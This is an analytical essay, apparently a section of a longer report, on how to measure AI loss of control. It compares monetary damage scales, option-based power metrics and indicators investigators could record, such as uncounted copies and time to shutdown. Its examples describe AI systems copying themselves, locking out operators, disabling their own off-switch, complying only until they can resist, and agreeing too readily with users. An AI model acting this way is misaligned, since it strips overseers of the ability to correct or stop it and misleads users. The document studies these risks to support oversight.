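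But every real case is in the left-hand column, so the incidents don't show that failures with little monetary damage lead to catastrophe. Companies found and contained the breaches, which is what Carlsmith expects to happen with warning shots. In the tests at OpenAI, models were asked to find security flaws and ran with reduced safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Many small failures could mean that a large one is coming, or that people are learning to prevent it.

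The lack of confirmed cases in the right-hand column is only weakly reassuring. A large and permanent loss of control would be hard to miss, so people can be confident that it hasn't happened. A small-damage case would be much harder to spot, because a hidden system would leave few traces by design and gradual disempowerment has no obvious starting date. The possibility of undetected cases isn't evidence of danger, but a low damage total can't rule them out.

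## What would measure lost control more directly than money does?

Money could still be a useful proxy for lost control if monetary damage is easier to estimate and the two tend to rise and fall together. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, make the most explicit case for this in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). To help policymakers tell minor failures from grave ones, they placed scenarios from the literature on a graph, using estimated economic damage to decide where each one goes.

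### A scale built from damage

Stix and colleagues read 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 whose outcomes were specific enough to price. For six of these they found an existing estimate of the same or a similar event, and for the other six they made their own rough calculation.

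The graph's two axes are severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set off. Harm can be irreversible without being persistent. For example, engineers might stop a system within a minute, but only after it has deleted the only copy of an archive.

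The graph has three bands. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the line between the first two bands at $1.4 billion. They based it on a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies listed the events that could threaten the whole country. A cyberattack on data qualified if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. At the top of the scale, they set extinction at $550 trillion.

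They use monetary damage to measure both severity and persistence. They argue that an event usually costs more if it hurts more people or hurts them more badly, and they cite studies of power cuts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes. They also argue that harm which is hard to interrupt lasts longer and therefore costs more. Blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises tend to cost more the longer they go on. Economic estimates are also standardised and easy to find.

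To turn dollars into a score from 0 to 100, they use a logarithm:

score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(damage in dollars) / log<sub>10</sub>(550 trillion)

The table gives seven of the estimates, with the scores that follow from this formula.

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI copies itself and steals billions of dollars | Low reading of "billions" | $3 billion | 64 |
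| Email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | One year's medical costs for 2.74 million more Americans with anxiety | $6.3 billion | 66 |
| AI systems running power grids cut supply and block operators | 5 to 15 per cent of US and EU demand unmet for three months | $2.3 trillion | 84 |
| Security AI locks administrators out across the United States | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
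| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | Cost of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| AI releases a highly lethal virus | Deaths of 25 to 35 per cent of humanity at $50,000 each | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | Average of the world's total wealth and an estimate based on $50,000 per life | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

### Does the proxy work?

Stix and colleagues use one damage estimate for both severity and persistence, so each scenario gets the same score on both axes and all 12 points lie on a diagonal line. The graph therefore can't show an event that is severe but easy to stop, or mild but unstoppable. They explain that the scenarios rarely include enough detail to estimate persistence separately, and they believe severity and persistence are roughly equivalent for the cases on the graph.

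The first two rows of the table make that hard to accept. In the first scenario, an AI system hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, bribes people with stolen money, and empties the bank account of anyone who tries to stop it. In the second, an email assistant gradually makes people easier to offend, and they don't notice for years. That harm would linger, but nothing in the scenario suggests that the assistant resists being switched off. The scale rates the email assistant as slightly more persistent than the self-copying system because treating millions of people for anxiety costs more than the theft.

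The argument for using total damage to measure how long a failure lasted depends on most failures costing about the same per day. Suppose an AI system that nobody can stop costs its victims $1 million a day. After three years the total would be about $1.1 billion, which is still in the band for events that are easy to contain. The CrowdStrike outage, which people could reverse, caused about five times as much damage.

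In the power grid case, Stix and colleagues had to decide how long the harm lasted before they could price it. They assumed three months of shortages, and assuming six would have doubled the estimate. The dollar figure therefore doesn't measure how persistent the blackout would be, because they assumed its duration to calculate the figure.

Requiring each scenario to have a price also affects which ones appear in the graph. This requirement removed 28 of the 40, some because they were so uncertain that a single estimate would have meant little. Extinction was easy to price, since an analyst only has to price everything at once, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may have distorted the results. A scenario in which people lose the power to change course while the economy does well would be among the hardest to price. The graph therefore can't show how rare such scenarios are in the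 literature.

Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because its outcome is too uncertain. But two of the four scenarios they price as extinction come from arguments about disempowerment, including Carlsmith's. They justify the price by quoting his remark that extinction is one "salient route" to disempowerment. The graph omits the other possibility in his fifth premise, that people survive but never regain influence.

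### Why a trillion dollars scores 81

On this scale, Carlsmith's $1 trillion threshold scores 81 out of 100, although it is 1/550 of the value at the top. Each tenfold increase in damage adds only about 7 points. A failure that costs $23 million scores 50, so someone who took the scores literally would think it half as bad as the end of humanity.

A logarithmic axis is reasonable for displaying such different amounts. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 100, a trillion dollars would sit at 0.2, and most of the scenarios would be hard to tell apart. Stix and colleagues also say that their units are arbitrary. But a policymaker would be making a mistake by averaging the scores, or by treating the 19 points between a trillion dollars and extinction as a small step.

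The score also depends on where the scale starts and ends. A trillion dollars would score 84 if the scale started at one cent of damage instead of one dollar, or 70 if it ended at $114 quadrillion, the cost of everyone's deaths at the American value of a life. Stix and colleagues get a much lower top value partly because they use the judge Richard Posner's estimate, which values a life at $50,000.

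The $1.4 billion threshold is also a choice. The same American assessment used a lower threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI failure that damaged a power station could therefore count as a national emergency in that assessment but only as a deviation in the *Playbook*.

Stix and colleagues wanted a high threshold because they don't think every disobedient program should count as loss of control. One of their examples is an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. A term that covered all such cases would be of little use to a government. But the user could easily stop that agent from buying anything else, so requiring persistence would be enough to exclude it. A damage threshold would also exclude July's breach at Hugging Face, unless it turned out to cost more than $1.4 billion.

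They acknowledge that economic impact "may not be the perfect proxy", do not present any of their boundaries as exact, and invite others to improve the method. They suggest measuring severity by how far each victim's health or wellbeing falls. That would avoid pricing people's suffering, but it wouldn't show whether anyone could stop the system. They also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" in which people are already on course for disaster before any damage appears. If that is right, damage is an especially poor proxy in these cases, where an early measurement would help most.

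### The state before the loss

Safety engineers distinguish a loss, such as a death or a wrecked factory, from a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. A lorry with failed brakes on a flat road is a hazard even if it hasn't hit anything. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. STAMP, a method from industries such as aviation, treats safety as keeping a system within set limits. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts may interact in a way that takes the system outside those limits.

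A direct measure of lost control would have to show what people can still do. Barrett and colleagues describe two views of lost control. The more common view is that it is a hazard that may lead to harm, and the other is that it is a harm in itself, whatever the consequences. A tally of monetary damage fits neither view well, because it counts a hazard only after the hazard has led to a loss, and it doesn't count lost control itself.

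### Counting the futures that remain

Computer scientists have tried to define more direct measures of lost control for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues wanted programs to do their tasks without needless disruption. Their example is a robot that breaks a vase in its way as it crosses a room. Writing a separate rule for every object would be impractical, so they looked for a general penalty. It couldn't forbid all irreversible acts, because some tasks require them, such as making an omelette, which involves breaking eggs.

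They start with reachability, which is how easily a program can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = the largest possible average of γ<sup>T</sup>

Here T is the number of steps the journey takes, and the program chooses the plan that makes the average largest. The discount factor γ is at most 1. If γ equals 1, R is the chance of ever reaching y. A lower γ also penalises delay. With γ at 0.9 per year, a state that people could restore only after 30 years has a reachability of about 0.04, so the measure can reflect irreversibility where recovery is possible but too slow to be practical.

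A penalty of 1 − R for making the original state unreachable has an obvious flaw. It is already at its maximum when the robot breaks one vase, so breaking a hundred costs nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the current state c with a baseline state b and average the loss over all n states s that might come next:

relative reachability loss = (1/n) × Σ max(0, R(b; s) − R(c; s))

Suppose a port authority hands its cranes and schedules to an AI system. At first, the authority can keep the system, modify it, replace it with a competitor's, or return to human crews. The system then changes the access codes, leaving only the first option. Ships still load on time, so nobody has suffered damage. If the authority was certain to be able to reach each of the four options before, the relative reachability loss is 0.75, because it has lost three of them.

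This treats all futures alike. Alexander Turner and his colleagues proposed a richer measure called attainable utility preservation. It takes many possible goals, each represented by a reward function r, and asks how well someone could do at each of them from a given state. Krakovna and colleagues write its penalty as

attainable utility change = average over r of |V<sub>r</sub>(b) − V<sub>r</sub>(c)|

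where V<sub>r</sub> is the most reward that anyone following the best plan could collect. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. A program that faces this penalty therefore has a reason not to increase its own ability to pursue other goals, which makes the measure relevant to power-seeking.

Turner and colleagues later used the same idea to define power itself. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, they define

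POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over r of [V<sub>r</sub>(s) − r(s)]

The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which nobody can change. The factor in front turns a total over time into a typical amount per step. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is the best policy for most reward functions. This supports Carlsmith's claim that power helps with almost any objective, though real systems may not follow the best policy for any reward function.

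In the port example, suppose the values of the four futures are unknown and independent, each is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the authority will learn them before it chooses. The chance that all four values are below x is x<sup>4</sup>, so the best of them averages 4/5, or 0.8. With k options the average is k/(k + 1), so it falls to 0.5 when only one option is left. If each future keeps yielding its value at every later step, 0.8 and 0.5 are the authority's POWER before and after the change.

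| Measure | Four options open | One option left |
|---|---|---|
| Damage tally | $0 | $0 |
| Relative reachability loss | 0 | 0.75 |
| Attainable utility change | 0 | 0.3 |
| POWER | 0.8 | 0.5 |

As with quasi-option value, the fall of 0.3 depends on learning, because the authority's prospects would be worth 0.5 in both cases if it had to choose blindly. The example also doesn't show whether the remaining option is bad. The AI system may run the port very well, but the authority has lost the ability to intervene if it doesn't.

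### Whose options?

As written, these formulas describe what the program can reach. The AI system at the port knows the new codes, so it can reach all four futures as easily as before, and its relative reachability loss would be zero. Carlsmith's objection to measuring "potential" applies here, since good futures may stay open to AI systems that do not intend to bring them about. To measure lost human control, an analyst has to calculate what people can reach and treat the AI system's behaviour as part of their surroundings.

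Even then, a measure based on the best possible plan would overstate how much control remains. The port authority could in principle try every access code in turn. Without a penalty for delay, the measure would count the three lost futures as fully reachable, even though nobody would live to see them.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, address both problems. They define a person's power by the goals she could actually achieve, given what she knows, the mistakes she is likely to make and how others behave. The measure doesn't require anyone to guess what she really wants, because it covers every goal on a broad list:

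W = log<sub>2</sub> Σ V(g)<sup>ζ</sup>

V(g) is the probability that she achieves goal g if she tries, and the sum is over all goals. The logarithm gives the answer in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Someone who can reliably choose among k outcomes has log<sub>2</sub> k bits. The port authority therefore falls from 2 bits to 0.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more than gambles. With ζ set to 2, as in Heitzig and Potham's experiment, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth 0. This lets the measure distinguish a difficult recovery from an impossible one. If the port authority had a 90 per cent chance of regaining each lost option when it tried, it would still have 1.78 bits. With a 10 per cent chance, it would have only 0.04.

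They also combine the power of different people by giving each person a penalty of 2<sup>−W</sup> and trying to keep the sum of the penalties small, whereas a cost-benefit test adds up gains and losses. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, for a total penalty of 1. If one of them loses her last choice, her penalty alone rises to 1, so the total is above 1 however much power the other gains.

That protection holds only against a gain to one other person. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, for a total penalty of 1.5. If one falls to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3, the total penalty drops to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. In a large population, modest gains to many people could easily outweigh the complete disempowerment of a few.

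The measure also gives an odd result for people who have no influence. If a person can't affect which of four outcomes occurs, she has 0 bits when one outcome is certain and −2 bits when each has a 1-in-4 chance. She is equally powerless in both cases, but the measure gives her a higher score under a predictable ruler than under a capricious one. The higher score reflects predictability, which is valuable because it helps people plan but doesn't give them control over the outcome.

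Heitzig and Potham propose W as an objective for AI systems. In their analysis, a system pursuing W would often ask for confirmation before an irreversible act, because waiting leaves the person with a choice for longer. But it might disable a button that destroys it, since a destroyed system can't help anyone, and it might even disable its pause button if it estimated that its help was valuable enough. Total human power can therefore be high even when people can't stop the system, so we have to measure their ability to stop it separately.

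The system might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. W compares people's power now with their power at other times and does not include the AI system's power. W could therefore keep rising during what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

### Choices the formulas leave open

All these measures require decisions that can change the result, such as which baseline to compare the world against. Krakovna and colleagues use small simulated grid worlds to show how a poor baseline can distort a program's behaviour. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the program has to keep the starting state reachable, it has an incentive to take the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible. In another, the program earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off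 a belt. If the baseline is a world in which the program never acted, the vase is broken in that world, so the program can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to match the baseline.

Their solution compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, then follows both futures forward to catch delayed effects. In their tests, this baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour when they combined it with relative reachability or attainable utility.

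Measuring lost control also requires choosing what to compare against. Comparing a company today with the day before it adopted AI would count every option it has since given up as lost to the AI, including those it gave up on purpose. Comparing it with a world without the AI requires a forecast, as Cutler and Summers's estimate of lost output did. Comparing each month with the one before could hide a slow decline. If people's influence fell by 2 per cent a month, each monthly drop would look small, but only about 9 per cent of their influence would be left after ten years.

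The analyst must also decide how finely to divide up the future. Suppose they split the port's one remaining option into ten versions that differ only in the colour of the cranes. There are now 13 futures, of which 10 are still open. The relative reachability loss drops from 0.75 to 0.23, and the fall in power drops from 2 bits to 0.38, although nothing at the port has changed. Heitzig and Potham are aware of this problem and define goals as groups of states, such as "human crews run the port", but someone still has to draw up the groups.

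The measure also counts worthless options. If the three options the port authority lost were certain to be useless, it lost nothing of value, but the measure still records a loss of 2 bits. If it instead lost only its one good option, the measure would record a loss of just 0.42 bits. POWER can handle such cases if the analyst gives bad futures a low value, but that requires judging what the futures are worth, much as damage tallies require judging the price of a life. Unlike those tallies, a measure of options does count the options the port authority lost.

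*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) shows how many of these judgements are needed. It combines a person's ability to achieve each goal into a measure of her present power, combines everyone's power into a total for that moment, and then combines those totals over time and then over the different ways the future might go. At every stage, someone has to decide how far a gain in one place makes up for a loss in another.

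The last difficulty is scale. If 300 facts about the world could each turn out one of two ways, there would be more possible futures than atoms in the observable universe. An analyst therefore needs a simplified model, and an error in the model could make people appear to have options they don't have. Heitzig and Potham tested their method with one robot and one person in a small simulated building. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside, without being told where the person wanted to go. That shows the idea can work, but measuring how much control a government has over an AI system that runs its tax office would be much harder.

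### What an investigator could record

Simpler measures could still show whether people control a particular system. In Barrett and colleagues' method, a controller needs an accurate picture of what the system is doing, a way to act on it and enough time to act. Investigators can look for signs that any of these has failed.

*Signals in the Noise* lists 12 traces that might reveal an AI system operating outside human control and rates each for how easily outsiders could detect it and how informative it would be. The table includes three of these traces, then four quantities derived from definitions and advice discussed above.

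| Quantity | What it would reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and outside connections unaccounted for | Whether people could stop all of the system | Published trace, *Signals in the Noise* |
| Gaps between what the system reports and what it does | Whether operators know what is happening | Published trace, *Signals in the Noise* |
| Budgets, purchases and filings that show decisions moving to AI | Whether an institution is giving up control gradually | Published trace, *Signals in the Noise* |
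| Time from the order to stop until the last copy stops | Whether people can shut the system down | Inferred from the EU code's definition |
| Access not yet revoked | What the system could still do | Inferred from Stix and colleagues' advice on permissions |
| Time from the first unauthorised act to its discovery | How long nobody was in a position to respond | Inferred from Barrett and colleagues' model of control |
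| Time an essential service could run without the AI | Whether people can afford to stop it | Inferred from arguments about gradual disempowerment |

The number of missing copies matters because the agent may be able to start again from a single one. *Signals in the Noise* rates replication as highly informative but hard for outsiders to detect unless regulators can get data from the companies involved. Its experts had more confidence in monitoring traffic to the cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of a few providers for each reasoning step. Monitoring works less well if the agent runs entirely on its own hardware.

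Copying is another reason to measure persistence separately. Suppose 40 copies of a system are running, the number doubles every day, and staff then shut some of them down. If they can remove 50 a day, 30 are left after the first day, 10 after the second and none after the third. If they can remove only 30 a day, the numbers left are 50, 70 and 110. The damage on the first morning could be zero in both cases. The outcome depends on whether people can remove copies faster than new ones appear, and an investigator could estimate both rates within days.

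Time to shutdown is also easy to define, if it is measured until the last copy stops. If a company halts 37 of 40 copies in six hours and can't find the other three, it can report only that the shutdown has taken at least six hours and isn't over. Time to discovery is a separate measure. For example, OpenAI needed nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

To measure a system's access, an investigator needs a list of everything it was allowed to do. Stix and colleagues recommend drawing up this list before deployment and removing any permission the task doesn't require. In their example, an assistant that manages someone's email needs to read and send messages but not delete them, because archiving also clears the inbox and lets the user get the messages back. This addresses irreversibility for each permission without estimating its monetary cost. After an incident, investigators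 could use the same list to see which passwords and permissions to cancel, and the number still active would show their progress.

These measures also have weaknesses. A fast shutdown in a drill is only limited evidence of control if the system is complying until it has a better chance to resist. A count of copies is only as accurate as the logs it is based on. Companies might also improve the numbers without improving control, for instance by revoking hundreds of harmless permissions but leaving a dangerous one in place. Independent checks would help with inaccurate logs and manipulated numbers, but not with a system that complies only temporarily.

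Most of the quantities also depend on there being a particular system to stop. In a gradual loss of control there may be thousands of systems, all doing what their owners asked. *Signals in the Noise* treats an AI system drifting beyond its intended role inside an institution as the more urgent case to monitor, because today's systems can already do this. It suggests checking budgets and procurement records, which are easy to obtain but only moderately informative.

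A better test would be how long the institution could manage without the AI. If the port can operate by hand for two weeks but would need eight months to hire and train new crews, the authority can't keep the AI off without halting the port for months, even if the off-switch works perfectly. It could find this out by running the port by hand for a day each year. The exercise would cost money and slow the ships, so it would count as a loss in a damage tally.

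## How can damage to knowledge and politics be weighed?

If the port authority learns that it could manage for only two weeks without AI, its managers still have to believe the result and act on it. If they choose to ignore it, someone has to be able to overrule or replace them. AI could weaken both safeguards without delaying any ships.

Damage to knowledge leaves people less able to tell what is true or to form their own judgements. They may come to believe false things, or get so used to asking a machine that they stop judging for themselves. Damage to politics leaves institutions such as elections, courts and a free press less able to correct or remove the people in power. Damage to knowledge can cause damage to politics, because voters can't punish failures they never hear about.

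Political damage also makes other harms worse by making them harder to repair. Suppose a government makes one bad decision a year, and each costs the country $1 billion a year until someone reverses it. If voters and courts take four years on average to reverse a bad decision, about four are in force at any time, at a total cost of $4 billion a year. If the delay grows to eight years, the yearly cost eventually doubles, even though the government makes no more mistakes than before. If nobody can reverse anything, the yearly cost rises by another $1 billion every year. A damage tally shows none of this added cost on the day the courts lose their independence, because the cost builds up later.

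### Pricing democracy by its effect on output

One way to put a price on political damage is to estimate how much poorer a country becomes when it loses its democracy. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for such an estimate. It covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. In most cases, it counts a country as democratic if the Freedom House index rated it at least partially free and the Polity IV index gave it a positive score. It records 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it.

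A simple comparison of democracies with dictatorships would prove little, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Countries also tend to become democracies just after their economies have shrunk, which distorts a comparison of before and after. To deal with both problems, the economists estimated this equation for each country and year t:

y<sub>t</sub> = βD<sub>t</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>y<sub>t−1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>y<sub>t−2</sub> + γ<sub>3</sub>y<sub>t−3</sub> + γ<sub>4</sub>y<sub>t−4</sub> + country effect + year effect + error

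Here y is the logarithm of GDP per person, and D is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. The four earlier values of y control for the slump. The country effect controls for everything about a country that stays the same over time, and the year effect controls for worldwide booms and recessions.

The estimate of β is a gain of 0.79 per cent in the first year. Because a richer country tends to stay richer the next year, the gain builds up. It reaches about 17 per cent after 25 years, with a standard error of 5, and about 21 per cent in the long run, which is β divided by 1 minus the sum of the γs. A second method, which gives more weight to countries that looked equally likely to become democratic, yields a gain of 20 to 25 per cent. A third, which uses regional waves of democratisation, yields about 25 per cent.

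Methods with different weaknesses therefore give the same result, which is good evidence that democracy helps growth. The size of the effect is less certain, since twelve versions of the main equation give gains of 8.5 to 29.5 per cent after 25 years. All twelve assume that countries which change regime weren't already heading for faster or slower growth than similar countries. Acemoglu and colleagues call this assumption strong but not implausible.

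The equation treats the end of a democracy as the reverse of its beginning, so we can also use it to price the loss. A country that produces $3 trillion a year would lose about $24 billion in the first year after its democracy ended, and about $470 billion a year by the 25th. If we ignore ordinary growth, the total loss would pass Carlsmith's trillion dollars in the eighth year, after the new rulers had already had years to replace judges and close newspapers.

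This price includes only lost production and leaves out the value of being able to vote a government out. Acemoglu and colleagues quote a 2005 review which concluded that democracy's net effect on growth was "negative or null". Anyone who had priced democracy by that effect would have decided that losing it would cost a country nothing, or even make it richer. Few citizens of democracies would have agreed, so they must have valued it for other reasons too. According to an earlier summary of Acemoglu and colleagues' work, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, half a century of new democracies raised world output by about 6 per cent. A 6 per cent fall in output would be a severe recession, but losing all of those democracies would be far worse.

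The yes-or-no measure also misses gradual decline. It counts Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan as democracies in 2010, although Acemoglu and colleagues say both struggled with corruption and weak government. If a ruler took control of the courts but kept holding elections, D might stay at 1, and the equation would show no loss.

The estimate might also not hold in an economy run by AI. Evidence suggests democracies grow faster partly because they invest more in schools and health care, which make people more productive. If machines did most of the work, as in gradual disempowerment, educating people might add little to output. The economic cost of losing democracy could then fall towards zero, even though people would need democracy as much as ever.

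### Asking people what they would pay

Economists can also ask people what they would pay, as they might for the riverside wood. They developed these surveys, called contingent valuation, largely to measure passive-use values, the values people place on things they may never use.

The best-known case is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that hit a reef off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* explains that people who had never been to Prince William Sound, and never planned to go, still valued its wildlife and scenery. A count of lost fishing and tourism would omit their loss. Similarly, most people don't appear in court in a given year, but they would lose something if judges were no longer independent.

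In *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) asked a national sample of American households whether they would vote for a one-time tax of a given amount to fund a plan to prevent another oil spill like the Exxon Valdez. The median household would pay about $31, for a national total of about $2.8 billion.

Oil companies had good reason to object to such surveys, because the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the government to write rules for assessing damage from spills (Arrow, Solow and colleagues 1993, *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*), and those rules could make the surveys count in court. Exxon sponsored a volume of criticism. According to *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, the chief lawyer of NOAA, the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, then set up a panel to consider the objections. Robert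 Solow chaired it with Kenneth Arrow, who had helped to define quasi-option value.

The panel concluded that these surveys could be reliable enough to be a starting point for a court's assessment, but only under strict conditions. Interviewers should normally meet people in person, ask how they would vote on a tax, and remind them what else they could do with the money. The resulting valuations also had to rise with the size of the damage.

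That last condition was a response to an experiment described in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges 2010, first published in 1992). Researchers asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. They told one group that the plan would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Critics concluded that people were paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and that the number of birds hardly affected their answers.

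Defenders replied that the survey also told people that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 per cent of the total, so all three losses may have seemed tiny. In many later surveys, people did offer more to prevent more damage. In the magazine Choices (1993), the economist Alan Randall argued that economists have principled reasons to include passive-use values and only practical reasons to leave them out, so the surveys would have to perform very badly to justify leaving them out. This is a fair argument about oil spills, because omitting the values amounts to setting them at zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

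The method is harder to defend for political damage, which usually comes in small steps. If people give much the same answer for 2,000 birds and 200,000, they may also do the same for the dismissal of one judge and the end of judicial independence. The panel's preferred question, which asks people how they would vote on a tax, also makes sense only if they can assume that officials will count the votes and spend the money as promised. People can't assume this once their country has lost the institutions that do these things.

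### Whose money, and whose preferences?

Even a perfect survey of what people would pay would give rich people more influence over the result. Suppose one household would pay $20,000 to keep a friendly government in office, while 150 poorer households would each pay $100 for the power to vote it out. The rich household's preference would count for $5,000 more than the other 150 combined. Elections exist partly to prevent this, by giving every adult one vote regardless of wealth. An analyst can give a poor person's dollar more weight than a rich person's, but how much more is a political choice, and the survey was supposed to value the institutions that make such choices.

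Asking people what compensation they would accept would reduce this problem. It also seems more suitable for a right they already hold, since asking a citizen what she would pay to keep her vote resembles asking for a ransom. The NOAA panel still preferred to ask what people would pay, because those answers are lower and it wanted cautious figures. Asking about compensation also leaves the problem of incommensurable values, because some people would refuse any amount for their vote.

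If AI systems can manipulate what people want, they can also change what people would pay, and an analyst who relies on those preferences may record a harm as a benefit.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much short conversations can change people's opinions. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

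AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversations did. Members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. After the debaters had about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, it still beat them by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

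The reason seems to be the amount of information. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

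In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by less than 7 pence. An economist who used these gifts to estimate how much people value the charity's work would get a higher figure from those who had talked to the AI. She could defend that figure by arguing that they now knew more about the charity, but not if the conversation had been full of false claims. The political experiments suggest that such a conversation might persuade people about as well.

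The effects mostly faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, and AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. When participants in the charity experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, neither kind of earlier conversation detectably changed how much they gave. A price based on their giving would therefore also depend on when the giving was measured.

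Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in ratings and small donations among paid volunteers, not damage to a society, and some of the people persuaded may have ended up with better-informed opinions. Estimating damage would require knowing how often people have such conversations, whether rival campaigns cancel each other out, and what people would otherwise have read or heard. The researchers do point to a political danger that exists even if every campaign has the same AI, which is that the companies that build the systems could decide which positions the systems will argue for.

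### Harm that people rate highly

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude users' conversations, looked at ordinary use instead of deliberate persuasion. Another AI model rated conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one severity level of a person's.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Claude usually created this potential by agreeing too readily with what users already believed, and rarely by inventing facts. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

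These figures describe what a conversation could lead to. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in about 1 conversation in 2,000, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,500. Both rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

Users generally rated potentially disempowering conversations highly. But in a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users who regretted what they had done gave lower ratings than average. Those who had come to believe something false gave higher-than-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A survey of what users would pay for Claude might therefore pick up some of the regret but not the false beliefs.

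Disempowering patterns became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected a change in Claude, in its users, or only in the kind of people who leave ratings. The study covered one company's product and examined each conversation separately, so it doesn't estimate what happens to an electorate when millions of people ask the same assistant whom to believe.

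### Scoring each kind of harm separately

Governments have to compare floods with cyberattacks and foreign interference, and some do so without converting everything into money. *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands* (Wijnmalen and Pruyt, 2009) describes how the Dutch government approved such a strategy in 2007. It uses multi-criteria analysis, which scores a threat on several scales. A network of Dutch research institutes and intelligence services, known as ANV, carries out the assessments.

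For ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022), experts scored more than 60 scenarios. They used 18 criteria, which RIVM, the public health institute that belongs to the network, lists under six national interests. Financial cost is one criterion and deaths are another. Each has five classes:

| Class | Deaths | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Fewer than 10 | Under €50 million |
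| Substantial | 10 to 100 | €50 million to €500 million |
| Serious | 100 to 1,000 | €500 million to €5 billion |
| Very serious | 1,000 to 10,000 | €5 billion to €50 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 10,000 | Over €50 billion |

Another criterion, "violation of the democratic constitutional system", has the same five classes but no numbers. The experts consider political representation, public administration, public order and security, the independence of the judiciary, and constitutional rights such as free speech and the vote. The score rises with the amount of harm, how long it lasts and how many of these elements it affects.

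Separate scores keep a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another. If AI made a country richer while its parliament lost influence, the score for costs could stay at zero while the score for damage to democracy rose to "very serious". A reader can also dispute the experts' view of the courts without recalculating the other scores.

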